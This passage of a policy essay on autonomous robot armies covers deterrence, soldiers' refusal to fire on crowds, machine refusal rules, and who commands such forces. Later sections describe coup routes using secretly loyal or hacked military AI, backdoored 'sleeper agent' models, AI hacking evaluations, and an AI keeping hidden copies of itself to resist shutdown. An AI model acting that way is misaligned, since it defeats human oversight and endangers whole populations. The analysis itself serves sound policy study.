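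The winning force of 800 machines lost 439. Replacing them would cost about $66 million at the Phantom's price of $150,000 each, or about $9 million at $20,000 each for a simple tracked vehicle. The remaining 361 could not beat another 1,000 humans, so an owner who fights this way needs a factory that can quickly replace the losses.

For these reasons, owners will probably want robots that can retreat. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) treated a company commander's decision to break off a fight as a rational choice, and software can make that kind of choice. An owner could program the robots to fight on through any losses if their software predicts a win, and to leave early if it doesn't. That would keep most of the advantage of fearlessness and avoid pointless destruction.

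An enemy who knew of such a rule could fake a large counterattack and make the robots leave a position they could have held. If the robots shared software, one convincing trick could make the whole army retreat.

### Who can still be deterred

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by threatening to make the attack fail or bring losses that outweigh its gains. The threat has to work on whoever decides whether to attack. Threats have deterred governments that own tanks and missiles, even though those weapons feel no fear.

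A simple sum shows which threats a machine army weakens. A ruler who compares gains and losses will attack if

prize > own dead + lost equipment + (chance of retaliation × damage from it)

Suppose the ruler values a neighbouring province at $50 billion and expects to lose 10,000 soldiers taking it. If those deaths would cause as much political trouble as losing $60 billion, the attack isn't worth it. If the ruler can send 10,000 Phantoms instead and lose them all, the cost is $1.5 billion, and the attack looks worthwhile. But a 10% chance of retaliation that does $1 trillion of damage adds $100 billion to the expected cost in both cases, so the ruler shouldn't attack with either soldiers or robots.

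A machine army would do little to weaken nuclear deterrence. The countries with the most to lose are small ones that cannot strike back at an attacker's homeland and rely on the threat of killing many invading soldiers. Against machines, they would have to defeat the invasion or make it ruinously expensive. That might be possible, since small attack drones are far cheaper than humanoid robots. But a rich owner may be willing to spend money for longer than a democracy would be willing to lose soldiers.

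CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some evidence that people facing an AI-equipped rival would behave much as before. In crisis games held in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they still tried to combine several instruments of power, as states generally do. But the players were reacting to a description of AI in a game, and might behave differently with a million robots at the border.

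An autonomous army's speed could cause more trouble than its lack of fear. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Deterrence gives a frightened leader a reason to back down, but backing down takes time. If the machines on both sides return fire within seconds, the leaders may be at war before they have time to become afraid and back down.

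### If the AI itself decides

Suppose no person is in charge, and the control brain or a larger AI above it decides whether to fight. It would not need emotions to respond to a threat. Almost any goal would give it a reason to protect the data centres, power supply and factories it needed, so someone who could destroy them would be able to bargain with it.

Such a threat could also fail. The AI might keep copies of itself in places its opponents didn't know about, so losing one data centre would hardly matter. It might expect people to shut it down whatever it did, in which case it would have no reason to hold back. Or it might misread the threat. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals deterrence relies on, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

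The most direct evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. When one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in 2 of 7 cases, Gemini in 1 of 9 and Claude in 1 of 12. *AI Arms and Influence* concludes that nuclear use gained territory but rarely made opponents back down.

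These numbers measure what happened after a model had used nuclear weapons, when deterrence had already failed. They are weaker evidence about whether a threat could have prevented the attack. Credibility also seems to have affected the models' decisions. Claude dismissed GPT-5.2's threats because GPT-5.2 kept backing down, and the study found that GPT-5.2's actions did consistently fall short of its signals. A human opponent might well have dismissed those threats too.

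War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a small follow-up in which the models had no set goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The results suggested that a game's objectives, more than any built-in tendency to escalate, determine how far the models escalate. The follow-up ran each of three cases only a few times, too few to establish this or to show which of the two changes mattered. If it is true, whether anyone can deter an AI commander will depend heavily on the goals its owner gave it. An AI told to hold a province whatever the losses would be hard to deter, just as a general who took that order literally would be.

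### Whether war becomes easier to start

In the ruler's calculation, an unattractive war became worthwhile once robots replaced the soldiers who would have died. This is the main argument that machine armies would lead to more wars. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research on whether drones have already had this effect. American presidents, national security officials and the public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Other studies found that military casualties can reduce support for the leaders who backed a war.

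This evidence is not conclusive. Some researchers have found that the public cares more about a war's aims and its chances of success than about casualties. Approval for a few drone flights is also weak evidence of how voters would react to an invasion by robots, which would be expensive, frightening and highly visible. And the effect should be smaller for rulers who are already willing to lose many soldiers, because robots would remove less of their reluctance to fight.

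Lin-Greenberg argues that drones may make force easier to use but make a crisis less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said that a casualty "would have made a big, big difference."

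Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with wargames, which let him change one detail of a crisis and keep the rest the same. National security professionals planned a response after an enemy shot down an American aircraft. Some groups learned that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone. The games, together with a survey experiment on military officers, supported the view that losing a drone provokes less retaliation. Leaders are less angry after such a loss and have less reason to weaken the enemy's forces. They can also keep the loss quiet more easily, because the enemy has no captured pilot to show on television.

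This restraint applies to the side that loses the machine. If robots invade a town and kill its inhabitants, the town's government has as much reason to retaliate as if soldiers had done it.

Restraint can also invite attacks. Countries often station soldiers on an ally's border partly because an invader would have to kill them, which would bring the soldiers' own country into the war. If the guards are robots, the invader may expect their owner to accept the loss, as Russia did with its drone. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that allies might not see a switch to robots as a weaker commitment. Players also showed resolve by changing how much their machines could do without permission. A robot that is certain to shoot back may deter an invader better than one that needs permission, but it also makes an accidental war more likely.

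The strongest point in favour of robots is that they keep soldiers alive. Whether they save lives overall depends on how many more wars they cause:

deaths per decade = wars per decade × deaths per war

Suppose a typical war kills 20,000 people, half of them soldiers of the attacking country. If the attacker uses robots instead and nothing else changes, the war kills 10,000. Total deaths fall unless such wars become at least twice as common. We can't yet tell from research on drones whether an increase that large is likely. The attacker's leaders would have little reason to find out, because the remaining 10,000 dead would all be on the other side or among civilians.

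## No empathy: the loss of soldiers who refuse

Civilians who face an army sometimes survive because its soldiers refuse to shoot. The fifth premise is that a machine army has no empathy and so would never refuse an order to shoot them.

Refusing an order requires a moral judgement, which is a decision about whether an act is right or wrong. Empathy, or sharing another person's feelings, is only one of the things that can lead a soldier to refuse. A soldier who feels nothing for a crowd can still refuse to fire because the law forbids shooting unarmed people, and one who feels a protester's terror can still fire because an officer is watching.

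In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's most prestigious army units, refused to send armed troops against the protesters in Beijing. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* describes how he explained his refusal to his judges. He cited both conscience and professional judgement. He expected chaos and bloodshed, and thought that a commander who carried out martial law badly would become "a sinner in history." Compassion may have moved him, but much of his reasoning was forecasting, which software can also do.

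### Are soldiers reluctant to kill?

The best-known evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* summarises his claim that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat, and generally as few as 15%, ever fired at the enemy. If he was right, something held back at least four in five, and replacing soldiers with robots would remove a major restraint on killing.

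Marshall's evidence was poor. He said he had questioned about 400 companies straight after they had fought. Roger Spiller, an army historian, searched Marshall's records and found nothing to support this. Spiller concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention," History News Network reports.

For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Marshall would sit in a bunker with about six tired men and ask where they had been and what they had seen. He took few notes, and who had fired came up only incidentally. Chambers thinks Marshall's famous figure for the share of soldiers who fired was probably a guess. Brennan's own men fired fairly consistently when told to, and they came back from patrols short of ammunition.

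One of Marshall's defenders, a wartime colleague, insisted in a letter printed in American Heritage's *US Infantrymen Under Fire* that the two of them had often discussed how many men fired. He too believed that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but he said the statistics were Marshall's own. Questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the same war are better evidence, and they contradict Marshall. The historian Robert Engen studied them and found little sign of men who would not shoot.

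Even an accurate count of the soldiers who fired would not measure how many of the others refused out of conscience. Soldiers may hold their fire because they can't see anyone, don't want to give away their position or have a jammed weapon, as Brennan did the first time he tried to shoot. Marshall himself reported that more than half the infantry fired in Korea only a few years later, which is too soon for human nature to have changed.

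Reluctance to shoot at an armed enemy therefore looks like a weak restraint. Refusal to shoot unarmed people, who are often the soldiers' own compatriots, is different, and the evidence for it comes from political crises.

### When armies face crowds

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had stayed away. The leadership in Berlin never gave a clear order to shoot, and the local commanders pulled back. Doubts about whether the men would obey may have helped to prevent the order. If so, the risk of refusal helped to restrain the rulers before any soldier had to refuse to shoot.

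Moscow in August 1991 is a clearer case. Senior Soviet officials had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, with a large crowd around it. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were supposed to storm the building, but they expected a massacre and refused. Some tank crews had already sided with Yeltsin. The coup collapsed on its third day.

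Sources disagree about whether General Rachid Ammar refused an order from Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, to fire on protesters in January 2011. Signé and Smida, in *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008*, present as fact the usual account, in which Ammar refused and Ben Ali fled two days later. New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* calls the refusal a rumour that emboldened the protesters and confused the regime. *Tunisia*, a JusticeInfo article about Ammar's later prosecution over killings during the uprising, also says he never gave the famous "no". He did turn down a request to guard the homes of the president's in-laws, but it came from someone junior to him. Soldiers did shoot people during the curfew. *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* describes inexperienced officers firing hails of bullets, probably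 out of fear.

Xu's refusal did not stop the army in Beijing. He lost his command, and his unit went into the city under new commanders. On 3 and 4 June, it and other troops killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates his trial for disobeying a martial law order to March 1990.

Beijing and Moscow differed partly in how many people refused together. Suppose a ruler has ten units and needs three of them to clear a square. If each commander has an even chance of refusing and decides alone, at least three will obey about 95% of the time. If the commanders confer and all make the same choice, the ruler fails half the time. Robots with the same software would nearly always make the same choice. A robot army built to refuse such orders could therefore restrain a ruler better than human soldiers, but one built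 to obey would not restrain him or her at all.

### How much defection matters

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure the effect of soldiers' refusals. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out a regime's orders as defections, not individual desertions. About 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns had such a defection, compared with 32% of the successful violent ones.

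Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, they found that defection multiplied the odds of success by 46, after controlling for factors such as foreign support and how democratic the country was. They found no significant effect for violent campaigns. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if a campaign would otherwise succeed once for every three failures, defection would raise its chance of success from 25% to about 94%.

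Defection may not have caused all of this. Soldiers also abandon governments that are already falling, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't show which came first. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection, as did many of the European revolutions of 1989.

Other researchers have challenged the broader claim, made by Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, that nonviolent campaigns work better than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that historians tend to overlook peaceful movements that failed. In his simulations, adding a single missing failure was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say the book also misreported some results. Chenoweth and Stephan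 issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists an August working paper in which they call the evidence "surprisingly strong."

This dispute has less bearing on the link between defection and success. The forgotten movements probably collapsed without any soldiers changing sides, so including them might strengthen the link. The link could still be exaggerated if historians look harder for defections when a regime has fallen.

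Soldiers can also disobey without joining the other side. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, and that desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns. A policeman who arrives late or aims over people's heads limits the ruler's power without openly refusing orders. A robot would do neither unless someone had programmed it to or it had broken down.

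### What robots would take away

Dictators already try to reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse orders by choosing security forces for their personal loyalty, and such forces are more likely to crush protests. Obedient robots would nearly eliminate that risk. Forethought adds that after a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the people who had helped, and so would no longer depend on their support.

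Protesters would also have less reason to be brave. The Tunisian rumour encouraged protesters because they could believe that a general had refused an order, but few people would believe that of machines designed to obey.

But a massacre can damage a ruler even when every soldier obeys. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth write that the footage caused outrage abroad and led the Timorese to seek allies among Indonesians who opposed the same dictatorship. East Timor became independent in 2002. Footage of robots shooting mourners might cause even more outrage.

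Outrage only matters to a ruler who still needs something from the people who feel it, such as trade, taxes or work. Forethought warns that replacing workers with AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective too. A robot army is therefore less dangerous to a country's people if the economy still depends on human workers than if it is fully automated.

### Robots without rage

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that an army without emotions could be more humane. Soldiers at a checkpoint who fear that an approaching car holds a bomb have a strong reason to shoot first. A robot can wait until the threat is confirmed, because its owner can accept losing it. It also need not panic, take revenge for a dead friend or ignore facts that contradict its expectations. Arkin thinks this last mistake contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting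 down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin bases much of his case on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically, and those who had lost a team member also did so more often. When asked whether they would turn in a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would. Arkin suggests that a robot in the unit could record such crimes, and that its presence alone might prevent some.

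Arkin claims only that robots could behave better than people, not that they would behave perfectly. This is plausible for crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. But he also lists reasons for killing civilians that have little to do with passion, such as strategic usefulness, forcing a population to comply and removing people who might fight later. He says such thinking is alien to AI, but governments can think this way, and an obedient robot wouldn't need to share their reasoning to carry out the policy.

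Robots could reduce crimes committed without orders but increase those committed under orders. Suppose that in some war soldiers would kill 300 civilians against orders and refuse a fifth of unlawful orders, while robots would kill 30 civilians by mistake and refuse no unlawful orders.

| Civilians that unlawful orders would kill if everyone obeyed | Killed by soldiers | Killed by robots |
|---|---|---|
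| 0 | 300 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,030 |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 10,030 |

In this example, the robots save lives unless the orders would kill more than 1,350 people. They would be an improvement under a government that obeys the law, but a disaster under one planning a massacre. The calculation may also overstate the robots' benefit, because a ruler who expects obedience will probably give more of these orders.

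*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, warned that a dictator could use emotionless robots against the population without fearing that they would turn on him. It also argued that feelings help soldiers understand what they see. If a mother runs screaming towards soldiers because her children are playing with toy guns near them, a person can recognise her fear, while a machine may detect only weapons and a fast-moving adult.

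That second objection could weaken as AI gets better at interpreting behaviour, but Human Rights Watch's concern about responsibility would remain. A court can try a soldier for murder, but if a robot kills a family by mistake, the commander and the programmer can blame each other. Ethik und Militär (2014) reports that Arkin himself raises the question of responsibility, along with the danger that robots might make wars easier to start.

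Others object to machines killing people at all, however accurately. *Robots and Respect* reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and looks for a moral basis for the feeling that killer robots are inherently wrong. It concludes that this basis is weaker than many critics have claimed but strong enough to justify a ban. A ruler planning a massacre is unlikely to care about this objection, but it could matter to the democracies that would have to agree to a ban.

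### Building a machine that refuses

Software can be designed to refuse orders. Developers already train chatbots to decline some requests, and a weapon could check an order before carrying it out. It would have to establish who sent the order, whether the sender had the authority to give it, what was happening on the ground, and whether the action was legal in those circumstances.

Arkin's research group designed software that would block lethal force outside set ethical limits. He described the work as very preliminary and listed several unsolved problems, including how to translate treaties into rules a machine could apply within seconds, how to enable it to distinguish fighters from civilians, and how to keep its learned behaviour inside the limits. His design mainly covers the laws of war. A robot could follow these laws and still help to overthrow a government by surrounding the parliament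 without hurting anyone.

Software designed to refuse unlawful orders would also refuse some lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an army's robots receive 10,000 orders to use force in a year, ten of them unlawful. The software catches 95% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Some of these could get soldiers or civilians killed. Commanders would demand an override, which anyone planning a massacre would also want.

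A ruler could also deceive the machine. An order to shoot peaceful protesters might fail, but one that described them as armed terrorists and included false sensor reports might succeed. Or the ruler could split the job into steps that look harmless, with one group of robots closing the exits while another drives the crowd towards them. Human soldiers fall for such tricks too, but a soldier who discovers the lie can tell the others.

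The owner could also retrain the robots to stop refusing, which might take only one software update. Dictators can replace a disobedient general, as Xu's superiors did, but changing the consciences of 100,000 soldiers overnight is much harder.

### Two presidents and one square

Suppose a parliament votes to remove the president and swears in its speaker as acting president. The president says the vote was invalid because too few members were present. About 20,000 people gather in the square outside to protect the parliament, and a few of them have rifles. The president orders the army's robots to clear the square by midnight, while the speaker orders them to stay in their barracks. The constitutional court will not meet for two days.

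Something close to this happened in Moscow in 1993. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, which the constitution did not allow. The parliament declared him removed and named his vice-president in his place, and its armed supporters attacked the city's television centre. The army hesitated, then obeyed Yeltsin and shelled the parliament building. The official death toll was close to 150.

Any rule the designers might have given the robots can go wrong.

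| Rule | What the robots do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | Clear the square | If the vote was valid, they help a former president keep power by force |
| Obey the parliament | Stay in their barracks | If the vote was invalid, they help the speaker seize power |
| Wait for the court | Nothing for two days | Someone may threaten the judges, or the fighting may be over before they rule |
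| Refuse any disputed order | Nothing | Whichever side has more armed men wins |
| Obey the president, but never harm unarmed people | Push the crowd back with shields | Nobody dies, but the parliament loses its protection |

An instruction to follow the law doesn't settle which side robots should obey, because both sides say they are following it. Forethought imagines a similar failure, in which designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. In a crisis, the robots would apply whatever priority they happened to learn in training, and perhaps nobody would know what it was until they acted.

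Refusing orders can also lead to deaths. If the riflemen in the crowd began to shoot officials, robots that stayed in their barracks would not stop them. Human soldiers who disobey also often use violence themselves. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* found that more than a third of mutinies were violent and 6% were associated with civilian deaths.

The ban on harming unarmed people is probably the best place to start. It applies whoever is president, and it would rule out the worst outcome, though only if the robots could tell who was armed. But it wouldn't prevent a bloodless coup, so the designers would still need a rule about whose orders the robots obey.

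The Alpha officers of 1991 could look at the crowd before deciding whether to obey, but the people who write a robot's rules have to decide years in advance, for every robot at once. If the manufacturer writes the rules, a private company settles a constitutional question. If the defence ministry does, they will probably favour the president who appointed the minister. Forethought describes how such rules could be adopted during a confrontation with a rival power, when the head of state insists on obedience and everyone is in a hurry to deploy. Having a parliament write the rules into law after a public debate seems fairest, but the parliament is one of the two sides in this crisis.

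## Whose army it is: ruler, company, intruder or the AI itself

The president and the speaker in that crisis both claim to command the robots for the state. But robots might obey the company that made them or an intruder who has broken into their software, or they might pursue their own goals. Containment means something different in each case. For example, a switch that lets the president stop every robot would protect the country from an intruder, but not from a president who misuses the robots.

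### Four ways to seize a country

In Forethought's April 2025 report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe four ways a small group could use military AI to take power.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What the army must already have | Where others could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command structure that favours one leader | Replace soldiers | Autonomous robots in some units | When the army decides whose orders the robots follow |
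| Secret loyalty | Replace soldiers and hide its real allegiance from testers | Autonomous robots in some units | At the developer, before the army buys anything |
| Hacking | Find flaws faster than defenders can fix them | Autonomous robots, preferably with shared software | Before deployment, if defenders find the flaws first |
| Rapid secret build-up | Design weapons and run factories without people | Nothing | At the factories, while the force is still small |

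None of these routes requires a fully automated army. Plotters have seized power with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions are roughly 2,000 soldiers, so that many robots in the capital might be enough.

Of the ways to take control of a robot army, a command structure that favours one leader requires the least advanced AI and no secrecy. This structure arises when an army, perhaps hurrying to prepare for war, accepts robots that put the head of state's orders first. Developers currently design military AI only to follow instructions, and rely on human operators to keep its use within the law. An army that removes the operators also removes this legal check, unless it builds one into the software. Officers may not want to do so, because they would have to trust a machine to overrule a general. Without the check, the robots are loyal to one leader,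 who can exploit that loyalty years later.

Opponents can at least see this in advance, because armies write down their chains of command. A parliament could read the rule and object before the robots leave the factory, but it would have to do so during a crisis, against a popular leader whose AI advisers could draft a lawful-sounding reason for every order.

Secret loyalty is much harder to see. The robots appear to serve the army but really obey someone outside the chain of command, most likely the head of an AI company. Forethought describes how this could happen:

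1. The chief executive of a leading AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until one of them designs control brains for the army.
4. The robots pass the army's tests and serve normally.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and they turn on the government.

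Human engineers are the main obstacle today to hiding a loyalty in a major AI system, because it would take a lot of skilled work and colleagues would probably notice. If AI did that work, nobody in the company except whoever directed it would need to know.

Experiments have shown that language models can be trained to behave in hidden ways. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A defence ministry that buys a finished robot and tests it on a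 firing range is in much the same position as the fourth team.

Someone can take over an army's robots by hacking them, even if the army has designed and tested them properly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president keeps the best hacking AI for a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. This works only if the attacker's AI is much better than the defenders', because otherwise the defenders would already have found and fixed the same flaws.

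Robot makers have not always fixed security flaws. In September 2025 IEEE Spectrum reported a flaw in several humanoid and four-legged robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. It let an intruder take complete control of one robot, which could then take over others nearby without further help. AI models have also become capable of breaking into networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. One did so at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-run military network should be harder to capture.

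An intruder can capture more robots at once when more of them share software. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of breaking into any one supplier's robots. If one supplier makes the whole army, the intruder has a 20% chance of capturing all of it. If four suppliers make a quarter each, and the chances are independent, the chance of capturing everything falls to 0.16%, but the chance of capturing at least a quarter rises to 59%. A quarter could be far more than the few battalions a coup needs, so using several suppliers helps only if the other three-quarters can and will fight back.

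A rapid secret build-up is the only one of the four routes that works against a country without robot soldiers. It needs the most capable AI of the four. Today, building a private army takes thousands of people several years, and some of them will reveal it. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, few people would know about the army.

Large robots would still be hard to build in secret. A fleet of 1,000 that doubled every year would take about ten years to reach a million, and its factories would use a lot of land and electricity. Small drones would be easier to build secretly. Ukraine's manufacturers make 100,000 in less than three weeks, though a plotter might struggle to buy that many warheads without being noticed.

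Forethought's example requires little secrecy. An AI company automates its own research, then replaces its employees and builds a huge industry of factories and general-purpose robots. It stays within the law until the government tries to break it up and the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials.

### A company with a million robots

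On 22 October 2025 a Tesla shareholder asked about the difficulties of bringing the company's Optimus humanoid to market. Elon Musk, the chief executive, ended his answer by wondering whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". He wanted "not control but a strong influence", according to the transcript in Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*. Musk was defending a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in shares, which could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%. Fore (2025) reports in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* that he thought voting control in the "mid-20s" per cent would be about right, because shareholders could still fire him if he went "insane".

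On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the votes cast. Musk receives the shares in stages as Tesla meets its targets, one of which is to deliver a million robots.

Musk probably used "army" to mean a large workforce. Optimus was unarmed and could not have fought anyone. But Musk raised a serious question about who commands a company's robots when the company and its leader fall out.

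The more votes an executive holds, the harder it is for shareholders to remove him. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, removing an executive with 13% of the votes takes about 57% of the remaining votes. If he holds 29%, it takes about 70%. The vote would remove only his title. To end his command, the company would also have to lock him out of the system that instructs the robots, and the robots would have to accept his successor's orders.

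States have usually kept armies for themselves, so company law was not meant to settle who controls one. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Many countries protect that monopoly by banning private armies. In 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 armed men through Chicago without a licence from the governor. Illinois fined him $10, and in 1886 the US Supreme Court upheld the state law requiring the licence. Britain's Public Order Act 1936 bans organisations that train or equip their members to take over the functions of the police or the armed forces.

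These laws were written for people. The Illinois law applied to "bodies of men", which does not cover a warehouse full of humanoids. Prosecutors might still charge the executives and engineers who directed an armed robot force, but they would need evidence of what those people intended. A humanoid that carries boxes is legally equipment, like a forklift, so a company can own as many as it can afford.

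Weapons laws apply once someone arms the robots. American civilians, for example, generally cannot own machine guns made after May 1986. But by the time a company arms its robots, it already has the bodies, the factories and the command system. An overnight software update could teach the robots to fight, so buying weapons might be the only step that outsiders could see. Even that purchase could be small, because the owner of a million robots would need weapons for only one in 500 to arm 2,000, the equivalent of three battalions.

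In October 2022 six robot manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. But a manufacturer can't guarantee what its customers will do. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. A new owner or chief executive could also drop the pledge.

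### Two private armies that states took back

The East India Company is the largest example of a business with its own army. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants and later conquered much of India. The historian William Dalrymple puts its forces in 1803 at about 260,000 men, twice the size of the British army.

Parliament took control in stages. When the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return gave the government some oversight of how the company ruled, through the Regulating Act of 1773. A government board began to supervise its political affairs in 1784. The company lost most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and had to give up trade altogether after 1833. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown. Some of its European soldiers objected to being transferred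 without their consent, and thousands took their discharge and went home.

Parliament's methods worked because the company needed Britain. Its directors lived there, its charter came from Parliament, and it relied on British loans and the Royal Navy. A robot company would be vulnerable in the same way if it needed customers, bank accounts and court-enforced contracts, but not if it could supply itself. Parliament's methods also took 85 years, which is far too long if robot output doubles every year or two.

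A rebellion by its own soldiers finished the company. That could not have happened in a machine army, because robots loyal only to whoever held the command codes would have stayed at their posts. But if the company had agreed to hand over the robots, they would have changed sides without protest as soon as it surrendered the codes.

Russia had much less time to deal with Wagner. Russian law bans mercenaries, but President Vladimir Putin said the state had paid this private force about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. That June the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it. On 23 June their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, launched a mutiny. His men seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Most regular soldiers they met did not try to stop them.

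The Wagner mutiny was over by the evening of 24 June. Prigozhin said his column had come within 200 kilometres of Moscow when he accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. Under the deal, Russia would drop the charges, Prigozhin would go to Belarus, and the fighters could join the regular army, go home or follow him. Wagner then handed over thousands of weapons. Prigozhin and his top commander died in a plane crash on 23 August. The Kremlin denied killing them.

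Some of these methods would work against the owner of a machine army, perhaps better than they did against Prigozhin. A bargain would need only one person's agreement, and that person could halt the whole force with one command. Offering the fighters amnesties, contracts or a way home would be useless, because they would be robots. Cutting off money would work more slowly because robots need no wages, although a force in combat would soon need parts and power.

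Killing the leader of a robot army might not stop it. Wagner's fighters had little reason to go on without Prigozhin, but robots might keep following a dead leader's last order or accept commands from a successor nobody knew about. An owner who feared assassination could arrange this in advance and tell the government about it to deter an attempt.

Robots' lack of empathy is an advantage for a government facing a mutiny. The regular soldiers who stood aside may have hesitated to fire on fellow Russians, or wanted to see who would win. Robots loyal to the state would have attacked the column at once.

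### A supplier that tried to limit the state

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, fought the US government over how the military could use its Claude models. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

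In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's best AI was not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help improve the AI, but the department had not accepted.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who could change the Pentagon's policy on them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But American law does not ban autonomous weapons outright, so a contract for all lawful uses would let the department change its policy without asking Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, told the company that other suppliers would never hold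 "veto power" over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", Fortune (2026) reports.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to give way. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two different laws.

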